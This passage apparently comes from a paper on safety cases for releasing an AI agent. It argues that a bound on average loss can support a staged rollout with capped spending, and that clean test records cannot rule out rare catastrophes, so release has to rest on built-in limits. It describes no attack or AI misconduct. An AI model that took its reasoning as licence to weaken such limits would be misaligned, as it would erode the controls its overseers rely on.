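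A loose limit on average loss can also be enough for some decisions. If the agent saves $2,000 per episode on average, an average loss of at most $1,520 still leaves a net benefit. The developer can first release the agent to a few sites, with a shared account that limits total spending losses. The results can then be used to support a stronger claim before the first claim expires.

The objection is harder to answer for rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one site in a million will suffer a catastrophe, an evaluator would need to observe about three million independent sites without one. No practical test is that large, so a clean test record alone is not a sufficient reason to release the system. The case for release has to rest on limits built into the system or on knowledge of how it could fail.
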